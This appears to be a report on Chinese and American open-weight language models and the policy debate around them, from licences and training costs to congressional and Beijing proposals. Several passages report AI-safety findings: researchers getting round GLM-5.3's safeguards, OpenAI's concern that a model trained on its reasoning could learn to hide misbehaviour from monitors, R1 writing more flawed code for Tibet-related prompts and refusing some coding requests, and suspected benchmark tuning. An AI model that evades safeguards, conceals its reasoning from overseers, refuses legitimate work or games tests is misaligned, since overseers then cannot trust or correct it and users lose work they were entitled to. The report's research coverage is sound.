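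Z.ai has explained GLM-5.4's design in some detail. An ordinary model passes each word fragment through its layers once, whereas GLM-5.4 runs a block of 28 layers twice, which adds computation without adding parameters. Z.ai says this makes it as good as a model of two to three trillion parameters. But 송 (2026), in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*, points out that the company supported this claim only with scores from a 30-billion-parameter test model. Repeating layers raised that model's score on one mathematics test from 19.2 to 30.4. To find out whether the large model gained as much, foreign evaluators must for now test it through Z.ai's service. They may soon face the same problem with a bigger model, since 第一财经 (2026), in *AI进化速递*, expects Z.ai to launch one with three trillion parameters in December.

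The two-week wait was short compared with the months by which Chinese models trail American ones, and customers could use Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 through the companies' services in the meantime. But the delay affected early testing. Clark notes in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI was waiting for K3's weights before running its usual comparison of open and closed models. According to TechInformed, a preliminary British and American assessment had to leave out some tests because of how K3 was hosted.

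The table also leaves out the time between the end of training and the announcement, which outsiders can't see. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Chinese laboratories release models faster than American ones, and that this is probably the main reason they stay close to the frontier. If so, comparing models by release date makes the Chinese companies look closer to their American rivals than they are in the laboratory.

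### Licences

DeepSeek issued V3 under its own licence, which banned military use among other things. It switched for R1 to the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use, and added that users were free to train other models on R1's answers. V4.1-Flash and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5.2 also have MIT licences.

Moonshot and Z.ai have become more restrictive. Kimi K2 had an MIT licence with an added requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". K3's licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Companies that use K3 only internally don't have to sign an agreement or display the model's name.

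GLM-5.3's licence has a security clause instead. A company that hosts models for others and earns more than $10 billion a year, counting its affiliates, must pass a security review before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The threshold affects only the largest cloud companies, which are also the hosts that could take the most business from Z.ai. According to a headline from 第一财经, Amazon's cloud service began offering GLM-5.3 in October and sharing the revenue with Z.ai based on usage. The clause may have a commercial purpose as well as a protective one.

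Hardware is a bigger obstacle than any of these terms for a foreign government that wants to test the models, though a well-funded laboratory can run either GLM-5.3 or K3. GLM-5.3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes at full precision, and volunteers have compressed it to 217 gigabytes with some loss of quality. K3 has nearly four times as many parameters but takes up only 1.56 terabytes, because Moonshot distributes it compressed to roughly 4.5 bits per parameter.

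### What the R1 paper disclosed

All three companies published technical reports as well as weights. DeepSeek's R1 paper has been examined the most thoroughly. DeepSeek released a first version with the model, and *Nature* published a longer one on 17 September 2025 after eight referees had reviewed it. Developers of large language models rarely submit their models to a journal. The referees' comments and DeepSeek's replies are also public.

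The paper explains how V3's base model became a reasoning model. DeepSeek gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and a correct one earned a reward. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation then compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

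Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. The method needs no worked solutions from people. It also saves computing power because it doesn't need the second large model that similar methods train to estimate how good an answer is.

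DeepSeek first used this method alone, producing a model called R1-Zero. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers became longer, and it began to recheck its own work without being shown how. But its answers mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read. So to make R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, repeated the reward training, and collected about 800,000 good answers for another round of ordinary training. A last round of reward training made the model more helpful and less harmful.

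Outsiders could check the method. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues reported a similar effect in a much smaller model that learned to solve an arithmetic game. The computing cost about $30. Their experiment showed that the technique worked but did not confirm DeepSeek's reported spending.

DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 itself 41,000, and data preparation 5,000. V3 had cost $5.576 million for 2.788 million hours. Both figures cover only the successful runs and exclude salaries, failed experiments and the price of buying chips rather than renting them.

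A rough calculation shows that the V3 figure is plausible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each word fragment, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run, so each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is about a third of an H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision, or a sixth at the 8-bit precision that DeepSeek used for much of the work, and well within what a good engineering team can achieve. Anyone can confirm the 37 billion from the published files, but DeepSeek's own report is the only source for the number of fragments and the chip-hours.

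The paper also contains facts that no test of the weights could reveal. For instance, DeepSeek acknowledged that it owned some Nvidia A100 chips, which the United States had barred from export to China in 2022, and that it had used them for early experiments with smaller models.

### What the companies kept back

None of the three has published its full training data. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1 gives the number of training problems of each type and some samples. For V3, outsiders know little more than the total of 14.8 trillion fragments of text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* gives a similar total for K2, 15.5 trillion. Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, started the Open-R1 project to rebuild the missing data and training code.

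The missing data matters most when a model's scores look better than its behaviour. Clark saw signs in K3's launch results that Moonshot had tuned the model to popular tests in a way that hurt its performance elsewhere. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, and based the claim on an impression rather than a measurement. An evaluator with the weights can investigate by testing the model on new questions, but can't examine the data Moonshot trained it on.

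The companies have shared more of their methods and software. Moonshot published a technical report on K3, along with code that speeds up parts of the model, a communication library for mixture-of-experts models and tools for running many agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes a system in which a model attempts long tasks on some machines while others update it, so that expensive chips don't sit idle.

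But not every model gets its own report, and Z.ai published none specific to GLM-5.1. Its model card *GLM-5.3* attributes all of that model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the refinement that follows the main training run, and refers readers to the February report on GLM-5. *The Batch*'s article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* outlines the newer method, in which Z.ai trained the model in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. The article lists the training data as undisclosed. A rival could copy the method from this outline but would have to build its own workspaces.

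Information about costs is also patchy. After the press reported that K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, had cost $4.6 million to train, Moonshot's founders said on Reddit that the number was not official and that training costs were hard to state because so much of the spending went on research and experiments. The same problem applies to DeepSeek's more precise figures.

### Why give a flagship away

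Webster (2026) suggests in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups publish their models to attract attention, investment and skilled staff, and because they have too few chips to serve many users while training the next model. The founders' statements support some of these reasons better than others.

Reputation is the motive with the most direct support. In a July 2024 interview with 暗涌 (Waves), a Chinese business publication, Liang said that DeepSeek's real advantage was its team, since a closed model would give it only a temporary lead. He called open source more a matter of culture than of business, because engineers feel proud when others follow their work, and a company that shares earns respect and attracts talent. He said this six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous, so he wasn't explaining a success after the fact. After K2's release, Justin Wong,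 a Moonshot engineer, wrote more bluntly that the company had wanted to make a name for itself and that a closed K2 would have received much less attention. He also thought that publishing weights forced the team to make the model itself good, since outsiders would run it without the extra software that can hide a service's weaknesses.

Yang, Moonshot's founder, had taken the opposite view in an early 2024 interview with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun. He said that a company with a leading model would usually have no good reason to open it, and that companies that had fallen behind were more likely to do so. Moonshot published K2 after DeepSeek had overtaken it in public attention. Yang may have changed his mind, but his earlier reasoning explains the decision well. It also implies that Moonshot would have less reason to publish if it took the lead, which is no longer a remote possibility.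 Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Investment explains Z.ai's choices better than DeepSeek's. Liang said in the same 2024 interview that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money soon and that its problem was the American ban on advanced chips. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) describes the jump in Z.ai's share price that June. Investors may have been responding to the quality of GLM-5.2 as much as to its openness.

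The same article describes the release as an attempt to win users put off by the rising prices of American models. Some foreign companies will not send their data to servers in China however low the price, but published weights let them run the model on servers elsewhere. Zixuan Li, who leads Z.ai's international business, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025 that American companies wary of a Chinese API could use the same model through an American host. The arrangement with Amazon shows that Z.ai can also earn money this way.

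The shortage of chips is real. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its API for almost three weeks in February 2025 because it lacked server capacity, and it charges twice as much for V4.1-Flash at busy times. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 produces up to 200 word fragments a second when demand is low and 70 to 80 at peak hours. A company that can't serve every customer loses little by letting other companies serve the rest. But a shortage of chips isn't in itself a reason to publish a model's weights, because the company could instead keep them private and raise its prices.

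AI Plus, the government's main programme for spreading AI, can't have prompted the first releases. The State Council announced it in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out and also after K2 and GLM-4.5. Webster infers from the later releases only that officials, who could have stopped them, did not see V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 as an unacceptable risk.

Reputation and foreign customers therefore seem to have mattered most at the start. As the companies became better known, they had less attention to gain from each release and more revenue to lose. That may explain the stricter licences of Moonshot and Z.ai, and perhaps the longer waits. But Z.ai's safety explanation for GLM-5.3 is also credible, because the company's own tests had shown a large increase in hacking ability.

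### What foreign researchers found in the models

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics that Chinese developers censor, and reported that the new version reasoned as well as the original. This indicated that R1's censorship came from fairly shallow training that outsiders could undo.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, found a subtler effect that November. Its researchers ran the full R1 model themselves, so that filters on DeepSeek's service couldn't influence the results. With neutral prompts, 19% of the code R1 wrote had serious security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused 45% of coding requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike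 thought the extra flaws might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended them.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but in Z.ai's tests it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack on software, while GLM-5.2 scored 24.4. A foreign evaluator who had only prompted GLM-5.2 in June would have missed how much further training could improve the same base model. Tests of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro may also understate what the company could build, because Moonshot reduced the amount of hacking material in the model's training before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

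In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards and succeeded in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. At launch, Z.ai had described several layers of protection, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Those systems run alongside the model, and someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a cheaper rival is unsafe, but anyone with enough hardware can repeat the attacks on GLM-5.3.

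## OpenAI's gpt-oss and Washington's support for American open models

DeepSeek's R1 also put pressure on OpenAI, which had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The US government had endorsed American open models less than two weeks earlier. By the end of 2026, senior members of Congress wanted to give developers of such models federal computing power to help them compete with Chinese developers.

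### Why OpenAI returned to open weights

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company would publish any weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that the matter was not the company's top priority.

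Two months later he announced an open model. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave a commercial explanation. Lightcap said start-ups and developers had told the company they wanted to adapt models to specialized tasks, and some needed to run them on their own premises with full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Altman had planned the release for early summer. He postponed it in June, and again on 11 July without giving a new date. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* attributes the July delay to safety concerns. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed more time for testing because it could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI may also have had a competitive reason to wait, since Moonshot published Kimi K2 also on 11 July, but there is no public evidence of this.

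After the release, Altman gave reporters a further reason, in remarks that CNBC published on 18 August. He said that if OpenAI had not acted, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models, and he called this one important factor among several. This is consistent with what he wrote in January, although it was also useful to tell an audience in Washington. Lightcap's explanation has since gained some support, because Airbnb and DoorDash, which wanted models they could adapt and control, turned to Chinese ones.

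### The two models

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) presents both as reasoning models, like R1. They handle only text and use a mixture-of-experts design.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters active at a time | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts per layer, and number active | 128, of which 4 | 32, of which 4 |
| Size of the files | 65 gigabytes | 14 gigabytes |
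| Memory needed | 80 gigabytes (one data-centre chip) | 16 gigabytes (a good laptop) |
| Closest OpenAI model, by its own tests | o4-mini | o3-mini |

At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the larger model would fill about 234 gigabytes and need at least three such chips. OpenAI instead stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each. It also used this compressed format in the later stages of training to adapt the models to it.

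OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, the licence Meta later chose for Muse Glimmer. The licence does not exclude China. It lets people train other models on gpt-oss's outputs, whereas OpenAI's terms for its closed services forbid using outputs from those services to build competing models.

Users of gpt-oss can read all of its reasoning, whereas OpenAI shows customers of its closed reasoning models only summaries. OpenAI also avoided rewarding or punishing the content of gpt-oss's reasoning during training, because a model trained to produce acceptable-looking reasoning might learn to leave out signs of misbehaviour. In one demonstration, OpenAI told the larger gpt-oss model not to say "5" in any form and asked it to count to five. The model ended its answer with "about 4.9" but used the number 5 freely in its reasoning.

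OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o4-mini, a small reasoning model it had been selling since April. According to the announcement, the open model matched or beat o4-mini in competition coding, general problem-solving and tool use, and did better in competition mathematics and health. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes the slightly weaker claim that the model approaches o4-mini. The gap was wider in languages other than English, which made up little of the training data. On a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3% and o4-mini 85.2%. In Yoruba, the scores were 62.4% and 70.8%.

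Before the release, OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and in hacking. Neither reached the level that OpenAI's safety policy classes as "High" capability. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the dangerous version. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the work and recommended improvements, and OpenAI adopted many of them. The company cited the test results as one reason for its decision to release the model.

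### What gpt-oss showed China

OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, so the gpt-oss models were the first language models in nearly six years that a Chinese laboratory could get directly from the company without a workaround. OpenAI disclosed a good deal about the models in the files and model card, but much less about how it had made them.

| Subject | What OpenAI published | What it kept back |
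|---|---|---|
| Design | Full architecture, vocabulary of word fragments, software for running the models | Architecture of o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 |
| Training data | A description: trillions of fragments of mostly English text, strong in science and coding, up to June 2024 | The data, its sources and its exact size |
| Training method | A statement that it resembled the method used for o3 | Training code, practice problems and the base model |
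| Computing power | 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the larger model | How those hours were divided, and the cost of failed runs |
| Reasoning | All of gpt-oss's own | Full reasoning of closed models |
| Dangerous abilities | Results of OpenAI's tests | The versions trained to be dangerous |

The design of gpt-oss contained few surprises. Before the release, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had deliberately used only components that were already public (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). If Patel was right, a Chinese engineer could learn from gpt-oss how well OpenAI combined familiar parts, but not what its best models did differently. DeepSeek had published its own recipe for a reasoning model six months earlier.

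The figure for computing power is more informative. At 2.1 million chip-hours, it is somewhat below the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, and it comes to $4.2 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. Altman described the release as the result of billions of dollars of research, so the chip time for one run was a tiny part of the total spending.

An analyst can try to estimate the amount of training text from the chip-hours. At a third of an H100's rated speed, 2.1 million hours allow about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by six operations for each of the 5.1 billion active parameters gives roughly 80 trillion word fragments, more than five times V3's total. The published figures aren't enough to determine whether OpenAI used that much text, but more probably it ran the chips less efficiently or spent many of the hours on reward training of the kind DeepSeek used for R1.

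Outside researchers learned more from the weights. About a week after the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell who also worked at Meta, retrained the smaller model to continue text much as a base model would. It reproduced passages from some copyrighted books, which showed that OpenAI's training data had included them. In October 2025 another researcher, Lennart Finke, looked at the values that gpt-oss stores for each word fragment and found that some rare Chinese fragments from adult websites stood out. He then tried them on GPT-5. It recognised several, and Finke concluded that OpenAI had trained the closed model on similar text. An open model can therefore reveal something about a related closed model, although in this case it revealed only a detail.

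OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, two days after gpt-oss. The scores below are OpenAI's own, in per cent, for gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting and GPT-5 with reasoning switched on. Test conditions may have differed slightly.

| Test | What it measures | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, without tools | Competition mathematics | 92.5 | 94.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, without tools | Graduate-level science | 80.1 | 85.7 |
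| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Very hard academic questions | 14.9 | 24.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 62.4 | 74.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | Difficult health conversations | 30.0 | 46.2 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 44.4 | 88.0 |

A Chinese evaluator who had only gpt-oss would have estimated GPT-5's mathematical ability almost correctly, partly because both models scored near the maximum. In code editing, the same evaluator would have seen only half of GPT-5's ability. GPT-5 could also interpret images, which gpt-oss could not.

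Chinese developers also had better open models to build on than gpt-oss. OpenAI declined to compare it with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models and told journalists that others could do so. Within days, Artificial Analysis ranked gpt-oss-120b first among American open models but behind DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's largest Qwen3, both of which needed much more memory.

The release therefore let China study an American model in depth, though one well below OpenAI's flagship. China could get gpt-oss immediately, but its abilities were roughly those of a model almost four months old. OpenAI has never published GPT-5's weights.

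### Other American open models

In October 2025, OpenAI released versions of gpt-oss that sort content according to rules the user writes. There is no sign of a stronger general-purpose successor in 2026. OpenAI's list of releases from 22 September to 4 November 2026 includes several GPT-6 models and an image generator, all hosted products.

Google published Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence in April 2026, in four sizes of up to 31 billion parameters. Google reported that the largest scored about 84% on GPQA Diamond, above gpt-oss-120b. It built the models with research from Gemini 3, which it kept closed.

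Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that run AI, released Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026. The model has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. Artificial Analysis then scored it 36 on its general index, compared with 33 for gpt-oss-120b. Nvidia also publishes much of its training data and many of its methods, so foreign researchers can learn more about how it made Nemotron than about how OpenAI made gpt-oss.

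xAI, Elon Musk's company, published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, a year after that generation's launch, under a licence that forbids using it to train other models. Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. No Grok model is among the American examples in The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story from November 2026. Reuters listed Muse Glimmer, Nemotron and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling.

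Several smaller developers have made openness their main purpose. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes training data and code along with the weights of its Olmo models, so foreigners can study them more completely than any other American models. But the Olmo models are far from the frontier. None of these developers has published a model equal to the best closed American ones, and Meta's Muse Spark Open doesn't equal them either.

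### Washington's position, from monitoring to promotion

In 2023 and 2024 American officials mostly debated whether American companies should be free to publish powerful models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to study the question. In July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, reported too little evidence either to justify restricting the weights of the most capable models or to rule out restrictions permanently. It based this judgment on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what people could already do with closed models or other technology. The NTIA advised the government to collect evidence on risks and benefits, do its own research on safety and high-risk models, and build the expertise to respond if the evidence changed.

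The Biden administration kept to this in its export rules. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted weights that developers had published. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

Trump's *AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, encouraged the development of open models. The administration wrote that they could become global standards in business and research, and that the United States therefore needed leading ones "founded on American values". The plan let developers choose between open and closed release. To help those that chose open release, it proposed improving access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and working with small businesses to encourage adoption. It also asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),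 the government office that tests AI models, to evaluate Chinese ones.

OpenAI released gpt-oss 13 days later and echoed the plan's language about democratic values. Altman had announced the release in March, so the plan can't have caused it.

Congress and its advisers became more worried in 2026. In March, *Two Loops*, a paper from the congressional commission on economic and security relations with China (USCC), warned that widespread use could give Chinese open models advantages that closed American models would struggle to match, even with better test scores. For example, factories and robots running cheap open models would produce real-world data that developers could use to improve the next models. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) similarly suggests that the American strategy of prioritizing frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open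 alternative.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July intensified the debate. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) says the White House and Congress were considering several proposals to ban or severely limit such models, despite strong objections from Silicon Valley. By September, Congress was advancing a milder bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, Reuters reported that the administration was considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage that use without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing.

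In 2024, officials in Washington were mainly asking whether publishing American weights was too dangerous, but by late 2026 they were more concerned that American companies were using Chinese weights.

### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation into that use. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) introduces the investigation. The committees asked, among other things, whether American policy left companies to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

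Their first finding was that Chinese open-weight models are already widespread in the American economy, but that much of the use is hard to track. They examined three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarise the cases:

- Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
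- DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot base model. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base.

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures can miss most of the use. The chairmen also cited the leading repository, where Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year, but that figure covers downloads worldwide and doesn't show whether anyone used the models. The committees called their three company cases illustrative, and three companies are too few to establish a national rate. The evidence shows that large American companies rely on Chinese models for everyday work, but not how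 many do.

The second finding was that companies choose Chinese models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, a combination that American developers have yet to match in an open model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The best American open model came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. It was probably Muse Spark Open, which 智东西 had also placed below six Chinese models the month before. Reuters noted that the three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch easily between models, were all Chinese, though OpenRouter's customers may be more sensitive to price than most companies.

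The remaining findings concern copying from American models, Beijing's aims and security risks.

The chairmen compared Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argued that an AI model could be harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. Composer 2 supports this argument, but DoorDash's evidence partly contradicts it. DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could replace Chinese models in most of its other uses almost immediately. A model on American servers also keeps working without its developer, and the committees accepted that running it there greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

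The chairmen made 12 recommendations, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. In the first group, which concerns an American alternative to Chinese models, they called for a national open-weight initiative, asked the administration to give developers access to federal computing resources, and urged agencies to use the resulting models so that private buyers would trust them. They also want a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

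Other recommendations would restrict the use of Chinese models directly. Federal agencies and contractors could not use them for government work without a narrow waiver, and operators of critical infrastructure could not use them for high-risk functions. Other private companies could keep using them. The chairmen also recommended that the government systematically test Chinese models, so the rules for federal systems would have to let testers run them.

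These are proposals from two chairmen, and Congress has not enacted them. They appeared hours after Trump returned from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and that meeting may make the administration less willing to adopt the harsher ones.

### The case against restriction

Opponents of a ban usually agree with its supporters that dependence on Chinese models is a problem, but disagree about the remedy. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, calls an American ban a mistake. He proposes that the United States and its allies publish open models on a large scale and promise new versions on a dependable schedule, so that companies building on one know a better one will follow. Gpt-oss shows why the schedule matters. A company that adopted it in August 2025 was still waiting for a successor more than a year later, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had each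 replaced their flagships at least once.

Industry has argued more broadly for openness. In August 2026, when Zuckerberg published his essay against restricting foreign open models, Microsoft (2026) posted an open letter that also appears as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It compares open models with open-source software, which gave generations of American engineers a shared foundation, and argues that leadership depends on spreading AI through every sector. Both companies would profit from that, Nvidia by selling chips and Microsoft by hosting models. Brookings, which has less at stake commercially, makes a similar case in *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*. Closed models suit customers who want a maintained product with safeguards, but others need open weights so they can adapt a model and run it themselves.

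A ban on private use would also be hard to enforce. Thousands of people already have copies of the Chinese models, and the committees' evidence shows how easily a company can build one into a product under another name. Large companies would probably comply, but criminals and foreign intelligence services would have no reason to. A ban that covered research could make it harder for American universities and security companies to examine Chinese models, which is how outsiders found the flaws in R1's code.

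Supporters of restriction reply that the market will not correct itself. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies looking for lower costs would ignore security, as they always had. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects that the Trump administration's voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of AI models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, Chinese and American alike, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and a trade group for smaller technology companies. The public can't easily check this because, according to Bot Mutiny, the government has withheld all 30 of its records on the review in a lawsuit, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July 2026.

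The government can download an open model like anyone else, so the exclusion has little effect on what it can eventually learn. But the government learns about a dangerous ability only when everyone else can use it too. Review before release would help most with American models, since Washington can't compel a company in China to submit its models.

A drawback of the chairmen's national initiative is that if it produced an open model close to the American frontier, Chinese laboratories could download it on the same day as American companies such as Airbnb.

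## Beijing's policy, from encouragement to proposed limits

In the fourth finding of their November 2026 report, the House chairmen also treat the spread of Chinese open models as a deliberate state strategy. The Chinese government has encouraged open-source AI in official documents since 2017, and in August 2025 it made open source part of its AI Plus programme. But in October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls that would require companies to get a licence before publishing the weights of their largest and most capable models.

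### Open source in the AI Plus Opinions

The programme's main document is a set of "Opinions" from China's State Council (2025), the executive branch of the central government. Opinions are a common form of policy guidance in China, setting goals for ministries and lower levels of government, which then write the detailed measures. The State Council dated these 21 August 2025 and published them five days later. It addressed them to provincial governments and its own ministries, commissions and agencies, not to companies, although several passages concern what companies should do. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, coordinates the work, and each region adapts it to local conditions.

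Of the 14 numbered points, point 11 is about open source and contains five measures. Another point mentions open source briefly.

| Measure | Who would act | What the State Council offers |
|---|---|---|
| Build communities that bring together open models, tools and datasets | Government bodies | General support |
| Evaluate and reward contributions to open-source AI | Government bodies | Rewards, not specified |
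| Count open-source work in courses and academic appraisal | Universities | Course credit for students, recognition for staff |
| Find new ways to use open source | Companies, universities and research institutes | General support |
| Develop open-source projects and tools with international influence | Not specified | Nothing specific |

Only the measure for universities describes a reward. The State Council left other bodies to design the rest. It did not mention weights or licences, or ask any company to publish its best model. The document sets numerical targets for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices, which should reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but it sets none for open models.

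Point 13 of the Opinions also calls for more public spending, more long-term investment and the use of government procurement to support AI in general. It does not favour companies that publish their models' weights.

Point 6, on foreign policy, describes AI as an "international public good". It calls for AI technology to be open-source and accessible, and for helping developing countries build up their own abilities. Point 14, on security, calls for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The State Council had therefore combined openness with government oversight a year before the export controls.

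Most of this language has a long history. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, with an industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Open source was one of the plan's four basic principles. The State Council urged companies, universities and researchers to share their work, and in the same paragraph called for civilian and military researchers to share theirs. It mainly meant software and hardware platforms, since today's kind of large language model did not yet exist. In March 2021 the national five-year plan encouraged companies to open their source code, hardware designs and application services.

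The AI Plus Opinions extended this to models and datasets and added the aim of international influence. In January 2026 the industry ministry and seven other government bodies went further. Their opinions on AI plus manufacturing set goals of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem and three to five general-purpose models in deep use in factories, both by 2027. The opinions did not require those models to be open.

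### Whether the state drove the releases

If government policy caused Chinese companies to publish their models, the main documents should come before the main releases.

| Date | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | National AI plan | |
| March 2021 | Five-year plan encourages open source code | |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 |
| April 2025 | | Alibaba's Qwen3 |
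| July 2025 | | Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 |
| August 2025 | AI Plus Opinions | |
| January 2026 | AI plus manufacturing opinions | |
| February to June 2026 | Drafting of export controls begins; talks with companies | GLM-5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 |
| July 2026 | Reports of the talks; Xi Jinping's speech on 17 July | Kimi K3 |
| August to September 2026 | | GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
| October 2026 | Draft export controls on 16 October | New version of V4.1-Flash on 17 October |
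| November 2026 | Comments on the draft close | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

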